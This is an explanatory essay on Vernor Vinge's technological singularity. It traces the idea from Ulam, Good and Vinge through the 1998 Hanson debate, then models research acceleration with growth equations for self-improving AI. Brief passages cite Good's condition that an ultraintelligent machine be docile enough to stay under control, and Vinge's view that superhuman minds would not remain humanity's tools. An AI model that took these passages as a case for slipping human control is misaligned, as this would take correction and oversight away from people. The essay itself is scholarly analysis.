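# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity: accelerating research and the limits of extrapolation

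## What did Vinge mean by the singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which people create minds more intelligent than their own. Those minds then take over invention, and ways of thinking about the future based on human experience stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, named the idea in the early 1980s. In the version most people cite, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

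Other writers had similar ideas before Vinge, and many have since used the word "singularity" for different ones. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and remarked that Vinge's own 1993 paper mixes several of them, so it takes some work to identify what Vinge claimed. Some arithmetic about growth comes first, because people often mistake his claim for one about growth curves.

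### Growth and doubling

Suppose that a dollar buys 100 units of computing this year. If the figure rises by 10 units every year, the rate of progress is constant: the total reaches 200 after ten years and needs another twenty to reach 400. If it rises by 10 percent every year, the rate itself rises. The gain is 10 units in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third, and the total reaches 200 after about 7.3 years, 400 after another 7.3 and 800 after 7.3 more. Growth at a constant percentage is exponential growth, and the 7.3 years is its doubling time. (For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g).)

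Vinge's Singularity is an event caused by the arrival of minds better than ours, and he said repeatedly that it requires no infinity. It differs from both exponential growth and a mathematical singularity. Exponential growth has no singular point, because it never reaches an infinite value and no year differs in kind from any other. The apparent bend in its curve depends on the chart's scale. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. In one such pattern, hyperbolic growth, the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

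### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

The use of "singularity" in connection with technology goes back to Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped create game theory and the modern computer, about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. This acceleration, he wrote, gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

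That single sentence is the only evidence for von Neumann's view. In it, Ulam paraphrases a conversation after von Neumann's death, without dating it or making clear which of them said what. The sentence follows a remark on another subject, von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science, and Ulam does not mention intelligent machines in it. In mathematics, as both men knew, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite. It is not known whether Ulam meant the term that strictly.

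A page later, Ulam described how von Neumann made forecasts by extending his astonishingly detailed knowledge of ancient history forward through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's account, the method worked remarkably well for the Second World War but then misled von Neumann into expecting another calamity almost at once. Analytic continuation cannot pass through a singularity, so the metaphor fits with that of the singularity, whether or not Ulam intended it.

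The idea of thinking machines has a separate origin. The timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it from Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, who expected in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good sketched a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). That paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

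Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also wrongly predicted that, more likely than not, someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

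Most of Good's argument rests on his definition. If a machine is better than people at everything intellectual, it is also better at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion also depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, which the definition doesn't specify. Good simply asserted that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not pursued its worst consequences. Good described his machine as something people would use, but Vinge thought it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

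### What Vinge wrote, 1983 to 1993

Vinge came to the subject through fiction. The first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence and ends with a hint of how radically things might change if people did the same to themselves. In a 2003 *Strange Horizons* interview with Blaschke, he said he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983, he published a column of about 900 words on the subject in the popular science magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives that column as the earliest printed use, and Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

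In the column's central paragraph, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the space-time at the centre of a black hole. As a working novelist, he complains that nobody can any longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author who wants to set a story more than a century ahead, he writes, has to put a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. This is some evidence, but only about what science fiction writers found they could picture.

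Three years later he built a novel around the same difficulty. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a handful of people come out of suspended animation some fifty million years from now and find every other human gone. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a thesis on the idea in fiction, quotes the passage in which one character explains the disappearance. In the character's account, almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years. From the nineteenth century on, people extended the trends and made predictions that looked absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the moon, but they came true. Then, around 2200, people learned to raise human intelligence itself, on which all other progress depends. The character calls what followed a Singularity, not an extinction, meaning a point where "extrapolation breaks down" and the only models that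 would work are ones no human is intelligent enough to grasp.

In the passage, Vinge accepts that extrapolation worked for a long time. He expects the trends to fail only when their source, unaided human thought, changes. This is a narrower claim than the familiar warning that trends never last, and it also separates him from forecasters who simply extend a curve.

The paper of 1993 set the idea out as an argument about the real world. Its steps are these:

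1. Technology can produce superhuman intelligence, and by several routes. Computers may "wake up" with more than human intelligence. A large network, together with its users, may do so as a whole. The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.
2. Once such an intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much faster.
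3. Progress includes the making of minds. The first superhuman minds would therefore create still more intelligent ones, in less time than their own creation took.
4. Human models of the future fail at that point, and Vinge wrote that "a new reality rules".

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But he said the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware over several decades persuaded him of the date. Because these three routes rely on the same trend, they are less reassuring than three independent ones would be. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence, through networks and better interfaces, was probably easier than creating artificial intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in people, so he did not consider artificial intelligence the most likely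 route.

Vinge supported the second step with an analogy. Animals solve new problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests each variation by letting creatures live or die. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speed would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. If the analogy holds, it makes one large jump plausible, but it does not show that the jumps would continue, as the third step requires. For that step, Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason why" progress should not include the making of better minds. He also loosely called the outcome an "exponential runaway". If each generation of minds arrives sooner than the last, with gains as large as before, growth is faster than exponential.

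The fourth step depends on a distinction Vinge drew later in the paper between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is different in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which might never arrive at one human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand years. Speed alone might just bring the future we already imagine sooner. A future outside our models requires strong superhumanity, and Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what that would be like.

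### How this differs from von Neumann

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993 as a forerunner of his own idea, but he thought von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress", whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He repeated the point in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Both men expected a situation that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann attributed it to how advanced technology would become, while Vinge attributed it to technology producing something smarter than a human.

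The disagreement is substantive, because Vinge did not believe that normal progress would keep accelerating. Without superhuman minds, he foresaw "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted that progress would end in a comfortable golden age. In 1998 Vinge applied the same reasoning to nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. He thought that if only human minds directed such powerful tools, design problems would become too complex for people to manage and overall progress would level off.

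Different evidence therefore bears on the two ideas. Measurements of how fast technology and daily life are changing would test von Neumann's idea. They would provide little evidence about Vinge's, since a decade could produce many ordinary inventions without bringing a superhuman mind any closer. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) considered several comparisons for the singularity, including the printing press, agriculture and fire, and concluded that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest.

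### Why he chose the word

In ordinary mathematical usage, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry starts from this sense and then describes black holes, where in theory the whole mass occupies a vanishingly small volume and gravity near it grows without limit. At that point the equations no longer give physically useful answers.

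Vinge used the word "singularity" to suggest a point where the equations fail. He explained in his 2005 talk that he took from mathematics the idea of a place where some regular property is lost, and he added that nothing there need become infinite. A simple example is the absolute value function, which turns both −3 and 3 into 3. Its graph is a V. The value at the tip is zero, which is finite, but the slope jumps from −1 to 1 there, so someone who had seen only the left arm would predict the right one wrongly. Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. His third reason for the name was a joke: "the apocalyptic endpoint of radical optimism".

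Vinge had said much the same in 1998, when he said the metaphor was of a smooth, simple model that fails, so that "some more complicated description is necessary". This is a more modest claim than the black hole in his 1983 column, which suggests that no description is possible. He moved between the two readings for years.

Vinge also agreed with one critic that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was its suggestion that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He rather liked the critic's proposed replacement, "the transcendence". Sandberg complained that people took "singularity" for a claim about mathematical infinity and dismissed the whole subject as unphysical. Infinite progress in finite time is one of Sandberg's nine meanings of the term, but he found few if any writers who thought it plausible.

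### Three claims under one word

The most careful early examination of the idea was *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, for which the economist Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list. Vinge began his answers by reducing his position to two points, that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that such intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

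Both points are milder than his earlier claims. In 1993 he had argued that the event could not be prevented if it was possible at all, but he now called it a "plausible eventuality". *Wired* had quoted him in 1995 as saying that things beyond the point are "completely unknowable", in a passage that Elon University keeps in its archive of early predictions. He now described them as less understandable than before, and his critics were already disputing how much less. The summary also does not mention speed.

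One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separated three things that people meant by the singularity. Verticality is the claim that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates artificial minds superior to human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that there is a point beyond which we can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows from the laws of physics. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but that it was unclear which of them belonged to the definition. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third failed, there would have been no singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly.

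Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. In a passage discussed by Finney (1998), a participant in the mailing-list debate, he reasoned that people were already building devices that run simulations faster than the brain can, and that the resulting speed-up might well look vertical compared with the human phase of history. Vinge expected the transition to be very fast, but his 2005 talk allowed for both a soft takeoff, lasting years, with a beginning and end people might argue about, and a hard takeoff, lasting perhaps less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. Either would count as the Singularity, so extreme speed cannot be part of what he meant by the word.

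Bostrom's three claims make it easier to see who asserted what.

| Statement | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Yes, as the cause | Absent | Familiar human affairs end; no remark on prediction |
| Good, mid-1960s | Implied by "explosion" | Yes, through machines that design machines | Absent |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes, by any of four routes | Yes |
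| Vinge, 1998 | A plausible side effect | Yes | Weaker: progress is harder to understand |

Every version of Vinge's argument requires superhuman minds, the claim in the second column. He inferred the speed of progress and its unpredictability from them, with varying confidence. The three claims also call for different tests. Researchers can compare machines with people at a given task and can measure growth. Unpredictability is much harder to check, because a failed forecast may only mean that the forecaster was poor.

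Others have divided the subject in similar ways. Sandberg grouped most of his nine meanings under three headings: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. One of the remaining meanings uses "singularity" for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth starts to slow down, which is almost the reverse of what most people have in mind.

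In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described three schools of thought about the singularity. He associated Accelerating Change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extends a long record of accelerating technology into the future, and the Intelligence Explosion with Good. He associated Vinge with the Event Horizon, named after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no signal can return. That name fits the *Omni* column well but the 1993 paper less well, since the paper's third step is Good's argument almost unchanged. More usefully, Yudkowsky observed that the schools conflict, although enthusiasts tend to combine them. Kurzweil's curves continue smoothly past the arrival of superhuman machines, the point at which Vinge expected such curves to become useless.

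## How could progress in one field speed up the others?

Vinge expected superhuman minds to speed up progress of every kind, since all of it depends on intelligence. But people have to create such minds first, and he thought they would do so through several fields of research that supply one another with tools. An advance in one field can give another a single boost, but progress can keep speeding itself up only if the second also helps the first, as when better computers help engineers design better computers.

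### The links Vinge described

Better computer hardware would advance three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence at once. The fourth route is biological, and Vinge expected biology and computing to help each other. He thought AI research would benefit from a closer connection with living things, for example through composite systems that relied on biology for features engineers did not yet understand well enough to build. In the other direction, researchers working on artificial limbs could already connect nerves to silicon, which Vinge saw as a step towards linking brains to computers. He also expected work on AI to often be useful for amplifying human intelligence, and vice versa.

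One of Vinge's examples shows how one field can also hold another back. He thought that a link carrying 100 bits per second into the brain might work without targeting neurons precisely, because people learn so flexibly. A link of about a million bits per second through the optic nerve would need detailed knowledge of how vision works and a huge number of very precisely placed electrodes, and faster chips don't provide either.

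Two of the links are feedback loops. Vinge believed that the computer systems of 1993 would have broken under their complexity if the people who ran them had not pooled their knowledge on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups that ran on those same systems. The other loop is in chip design. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, so engineers have to hand more of the work to software, which runs on the chips they already have. In his September 2005 talk, Vinge said that one symptom of a world where the Singularity fails to happen would be software too weak to support radical hardware research.

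Fields advance unevenly, and if gains in one could never make up for slow progress in another, the slowest field would limit overall progress. Vinge touched on this in the 1998 debate that Hanson organised. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators, had observed that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, since those are the hottest trends. Vinge agreed and added that engineers similarly try to use large gains in one area, such as logic hardware, to compensate for poor progress in another, such as battery life. For example, a chip that needs less power makes a mediocre battery last longer.

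The remark is an aside, and Vinge did not say how far such substitution can go. An electric motor gains much less from a better chip than a calculator does. Chislenko's observation is also a warning, because someone who always watches the fastest-moving field will see acceleration whether or not progress as a whole is accelerating. Vinge's defence was that computing deserves special attention because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, so the defence depends on how strong that connection is.

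### Faster ways to test an idea

Researchers in every field have to test their ideas, so a faster way of testing could help many fields at once. Vinge compares natural selection, human thought and machine simulation, each faster than the last. His comparison applies well beyond computing because the same computer can simulate both bridges and molecules.

Human thought solves problems far faster than natural selection does. Vinge gave the factor as "thousands", a round figure for which he offered no measurements. Simulation need not bring as large a gain in every field, because a simulation is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Vinge wrote that in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", whereas a computed test relies on a model that can be wrong. Engineers know the equations that govern a circuit, so they can largely trust the computed answer. Nobody has such equations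 for a new drug's effect on the whole body, so researchers still have to try the drug on patients, and faster computers do not shorten the time patients take to respond.

Thomas Edison had no equations to predict which material would work as a light bulb filament, so he tried thousands before one did. His search became a standard example in the economics of innovation.

### Weitzman's arithmetic of combinations

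Vinge gave examples of fields helping one another but no model of the process. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman built one to explain where the new ideas in theories of economic growth come from. He treated each new idea as a combination of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to produce better ones. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, retell one of his examples, in which Edison arrived at domestic electric lighting by combining his own bulb with the established idea of a gas distribution network. Each successful combination then becomes an ingredient for others, as the bulb did for desk lamps and headlights.

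Ten ideas make 45 pairs. Each idea can join nine others, which gives 90, but that counts every pair twice. In general, n ideas make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Twenty ideas make 190 pairs, and 40 make 780.

The same arithmetic suggests why fields might gain from contact. Two fields with 20 ideas each have 190 possible pairs apiece, or 380 in all. Combined, they have 780, and the additional 400 join an idea from one field to an idea from the other. With ten such fields, about 90 percent of the possible pairs cross a boundary, though the share of useful pairs that do may differ. Fleming (2001), whose work Bazzichi and colleagues review, found that experiments with unfamiliar combinations led on average to less useful inventions, but the results varied more, so breakthroughs were possible as well as failures.

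Researchers also have to test the pairs. Suppose they can test 45 pairs in the first period, and that the number of ideas and the number of pairs they can test both double each period.

| Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs tested so far | Pairs still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 20 | 190 | 135 | 55 |
| 40 | 780 | 315 | 465 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 675 | 2,485 |

The capacity to process ideas grows as fast as knowledge does, but it still falls further behind the number of possible ideas. Weitzman's main conclusion is therefore that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn the many possible ideas into usable form.

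The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which new ideas come from testing pairs of existing ones, and each test costs money. It starts with 100 ideas and assumes that one pair in a hundred yields a new idea. Research adds 49 ideas in the first period and 61 in the second, but by period five there are 1.6 million new pairs to test, and in period six there are 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. Up to period five, the supply of ideas limits progress, and progress accelerates. After that, the research budget limits it. The budget can grow only as fast as the economy, so growth settles at a constant percentage.

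That result requires the share of workable pairs to stay constant. In Weitzman's model, growth can halt if combining ideas becomes harder over time, or become infinite if it becomes easier. Infinite growth would be a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Vinge rejected as his meaning. Vinge did not reason in these terms, but a superhuman mind would raise Weitzman's limit directly, since it could sort and test combinations faster than people can.

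How much that would help depends on how the sorting works. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, revisited the idea that combinations should matter, because in Weitzman's model their number stops affecting growth in the long run. In Jones's model, ideas differ in quality, and better ones are increasingly rare. If quality follows a bell curve, a researcher starting at the average needs to examine about two combinations to find an improvement, while one already five standard deviations above it needs to examine more than three million. The number of combinations also grows explosively, which offsets the increasing rarity of improvements and keeps growth steady. But Jones assumes that researchers can sort through the combinations without using any resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that progress would slow if sorting did use resources.

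Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018) assumed that people become worse at sorting through combinations of ideas as the combinations multiply. They doubted that AI could remove this problem for good, though they accepted that it could speed up particular fields for a time. The essay gives the example of 266 ideas, which can be combined in groups of any size in about 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could search them all, but inventors do not search exhaustively. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that sterile combinations never even entered his mind. Whether AI can remove the problem depends on whether it can learn to skip such combinations as well as he did, or better, and counting combinations does not show whether it can.

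### When automation leads to smaller steps

Even if AI makes distant ideas easier to combine, firms may not want to combine them. In a model by Bazzichi and colleagues, each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge. AI performs a given share of the research tasks, and people perform the rest. A larger share for AI makes success more likely at every distance and improves the odds most for distant combinations. At first sight, this should lead firms to combine more distant ideas.

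Competition can reverse this. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next discovery displaces it, and AI speeds up its rivals too. A distant combination also opens up more follow-up research than a near one, which draws in more rivals and shortens the monopoly further. Past a certain level of automation, the lost profit can outweigh the benefit of easier search, and firms go back to nearer combinations. If distant combinations opened up no more follow-up research than near ones, more automation would never have this effect.

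Smaller steps need not mean slower growth, because firms may take them more often. The model's expected yearly growth of knowledge, measured in logarithms, is

g = H × ln Q,

where H is the average number of discoveries per year and Q is the factor by which each one multiplies the stock of knowledge. Bazzichi and colleagues simulated two main cases. In the first, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI performs about 80 percent of research tasks, but discoveries then become so frequent that growth keeps rising. In the second, they assumed that distant discoveries add more knowledge and open up more follow-up research, and that new firms get in one another's way less, so that rivals arrive faster. Distance now peaks at about 25 percent automation and growth at about 70 percent. Beyond that point, more automation slows the growth of knowledge, because the additional discoveries no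 longer make up for their smaller size.

The percentages depend on parameter values chosen for a simulation, so they are not forecasts of when research will slow down. The share of automated tasks is set outside the model, people always do some of the tasks, and in the main version the price of AI rises in step with knowledge. AI never improves AI in this model, so it cannot be used to test Vinge's runaway scenario. It does show that faster research and closer contact between fields need not occur together. A firm treats the rivals that a bold discovery would attract as a cost and ignores what everyone else would gain from those rivals' work. As long as each discovery multiplies knowledge by less than about 2.7, society would benefit if firms attempted somewhat bolder discoveries than they choose to.

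Evidence on how AI affects the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who examined scientific papers published from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63 percent. Part of the difference in output may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. By contrast, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to those with known structures. Neither study isolates the effect of competition between firms, which causes the narrowing in the model.

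### How progress might stop instead

Gunther Stent thought that progress would end because it succeeded. Vinge used Stent's golden age as his picture of a world without superhuman minds. Two Caltech scientists, Dickerson and Delbruck, set out Stent's argument in a 1970 review of his book *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Stent held that progress had been accelerating for millennia, but that people formed the idea of it only when change became fast enough to notice within a lifetime. He argued that it must soon reach an upper limit. His main reason was psychological. He thought that insecurity drives people to master the world, and that each success makes their children more secure and less driven. He also expected the sciences to run out of worthwhile work, because chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, physics was becoming too expensive and too unclear in its aims, and the human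 brain might be unsuited to the mathematics of the future.

Dickerson objected that Stent had overlooked the invention of agriculture, which also relieved people of the struggle to survive. A few early farmers may well have spent their spare time idly, but the surplus food allowed others to stop farming and become full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. A scholar of hunting could not have foreseen any of this. Agriculture is a good example of how progress in one field can free people to work in others. It also supports Stent in one respect, because it shows that a burst of progress within a field can end. By Dickerson's own account, farming methods changed little in the ten thousand years after the first plants and animals were domesticated.

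Vinge gave a different reason for the same ending, which was that the work would become too complex for human minds, however driven they were. He noted that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his projections. Vinge reasoned in 1993 that without such intelligence, people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware would become very powerful but then stop improving.

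Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how failure in one field could slow progress in others. In his scenario, software projects that try to exploit the newest hardware fail, so demand for better hardware falls. Manufacturers slow their improvements, although they have reached no physical barrier. Materials research eventually stagnates too, partly because it lacks the new computers that would have supported it. Simple, regular devices such as data storage keep improving longest, which leaves people with enormous databases and no software able to make proper use of them.

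In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described Edelson's law, which holds that if knowledge is increasing exponentially, so is the number of inventions that people could make but don't. He credited the law to Steve Edelson and warned that he might have muddled it. In 2007 Vinge restated it in terms of important insights, and blamed the failure of merely human minds to keep up with accelerating technology. He added that people might begin to catch up if progress slowed.

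The law is hard to check because nobody can count the inventions people have failed to make. Weitzman's arithmetic gives a reason to expect something like it, since untested pairs pile up even when research capacity grows as fast as knowledge, and some of those pairs would presumably have worked. But in the table above, the number of pairs tested still doubles every period while the backlog grows, so the number of missed inventions can rise during steady exponential growth. For progress to level off as Vinge described, complexity would also have to reduce what researchers gain from the combinations they do test.

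## When does self-feeding growth run away?

Harder problems slow research down, while more or better researchers speed it up. Economists combine the two effects in one equation for the progress of a technology:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year. E is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and the constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's progress. With λ = 0.5, it raises progress by only 41 percent, because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

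g = c · E^λ / A^β

Past progress is now in the denominator. If β is 1, the percentage growth produced by the same researchers halves each time A doubles. If β is 0, they produce the same percentage growth forever. Between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help them make larger absolute gains each year, but percentage growth still falls. Above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

### Two assumptions about β

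In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer in effect set β to 0 and λ to 1. He reasoned that an engineer today gets more done than one with the same schooling a century ago because today's engineer can use all the designs produced since then. With these values, a research staff of fixed size produces growth at a constant percentage rate forever. Romer admitted that this made unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He kept the assumption because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and because it simplified the algebra.

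If β is 0, the growth rate rises with research effort, so a growing number of researchers should bring accelerating growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. He proposed modifying Romer's model so that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compared the two models and showed that this change amounts to making β greater than 0. Assuming λ = 1, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimated β at about 3 for the American economy but only about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips.

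### Fixed effort and growing effort

If E stays constant and β is greater than 0, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling of A takes longer than the last. With β = 1 and initial growth of 2 percent a year, A takes 50 years to double, another 100 to double again and another 200 after that. Progress never stops, because the equation puts no ceiling on A.

Now let E grow at a constant rate n, for instance because a growing population supplies more researchers. Rising effort pushes the growth rate up, and rising difficulty pulls it down. When growth is slow, the push is stronger and growth speeds up. When growth is fast, difficulty piles up quickly and the pull is stronger. Growth settles where the two balance:

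g = λn / β

With n = 4 percent, λ = 1 and β = 2, technology's growth rate settles at 2 percent a year. So technology can grow at a steady rate even while ideas get harder to find, as long as research effort keeps growing. Faster growth in the research staff raises the long-run rate, but a larger staff alone does not.

When β = 0, as in Romer's model, growth no longer tends toward a particular rate. If the number of researchers grew by 4 percent a year, a growth rate of 2 percent would rise to 4 percent after about 17 years and 8 percent after about 35.

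### When the technology does the research

So far the researchers have come from outside the equation. Good's intelligence explosion and the third step of Vinge's 1993 argument both bring them inside it, because machines improve machines. A simple version appears in the work of the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on making AI software more efficient, while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. If a new version needs half as much computing to do the same work, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

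g = k · A^s, where s = λ − β

and k is a constant. If β exceeds λ, s is negative and growth slows down despite the feedback. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ exceeds β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and growth is hyperbolic.

Writers on AI call this last case a software intelligence explosion. Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be more accurate, because A measures how efficiently the software does its work, not how intelligent it is. Since such systems could also try to make themselves more intelligent, he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

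The date at which the equation reaches infinity follows in a few steps. When A rises by 1 percent, g rises by s percent. A rises at the rate g, so g itself rises at the rate s·g, which means that

dg/dt = s · g²

It follows that 1/g falls by exactly s every year. (The derivative of 1/g is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −s.) When 1/g reaches zero, the growth rate is infinite. Starting from a growth rate g, that takes

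T = 1 / (s · g)

years. At 2 percent a year, 1/g is 50. With s = 1 it falls by 1 each year and reaches zero after 50 years. With s = 0.5 it takes 100 years, and with s = 0.1 it takes 500.

| s | Blow-up after | First doubling of A | Second doubling | Growth reaches 100 percent a year | A by then, as a multiple of its start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | Year 49 | 50 |
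| 0.5 | 100 years | 29 years | 21 years | Year 98 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 500 years | 33 years | 31 years | Year 490 | About 10¹⁷ |

(The rates compound continuously, so 100 percent a year means a doubling about every eight months, and a steady 2 percent means one about every 35 years.)

Weak feedback is hard to tell from none. With s = 0.1, the growth rate rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent over the first hundred years, and a small error in measuring s moves the blow-up date by decades or centuries. Before growth reaches 100 percent a year, the technology has to become about 10¹⁷ times better with s = 0.1, compared with 50 times with s = 1, so it is much more likely to reach some physical limit first.

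In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same result by experimenting with algebra software. As he brought the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt closer to 1, the singularity moved further into the future, but he found that it "never actually goes away".

### Hanson's two objections

In his comment in the 1998 debate, Hanson described how some people understood Vinge's claim that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones faster. They pictured an engineer repeatedly working to make itself 1 percent smarter. Each success shortens the next round, and the task never gets harder, so the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. In the equation, this case has λ = 1 and β = 0, so s = 1. If the first round takes six months, intelligence initially grows by 2 percent a year and reaches infinity after 50 years.

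Hanson objected that the engineer would make the easiest improvements first, so the later ones would be harder. Students, for example, learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the century before he wrote, without accelerating. For decades computers made engineers more capable, but their design tasks also got harder, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, did not speed up.

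This objection is a claim about β. A larger β makes s smaller, but it prevents a runaway only if β is at least as large as λ. Schooling may meet this condition. Moore's law is weaker evidence, because people still did much of the thinking behind chip design. The equation gives a steady pace when human effort and difficulty rise together. Chip progress would have sped up noticeably only if computers had contributed a large share of E and λ had exceeded β.

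Hanson also argued that a one-off gain in intelligence or computing speed raises the level of output once, without making it grow faster afterwards. In the equation, such a gain multiplies E by a constant. In the example where n is 4 percent, λ is 1, β is 2 and growth has settled at 2 percent, suddenly doubling every researcher's productivity raises growth to 4 percent. Growth then slows because researchers use up the available ideas faster. It falls to 3 percent after ten years and 2.5 percent after 23, and eventually returns to 2 percent. A ends up 41 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

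Jones applies the same reasoning to education. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, 20 years make each generation of researchers more than two and a half times as productive as unskilled workers. But the next generation, with the same 20 years of schooling, is no more productive than the last. Education alone would sustain growth only if people whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill also learned twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

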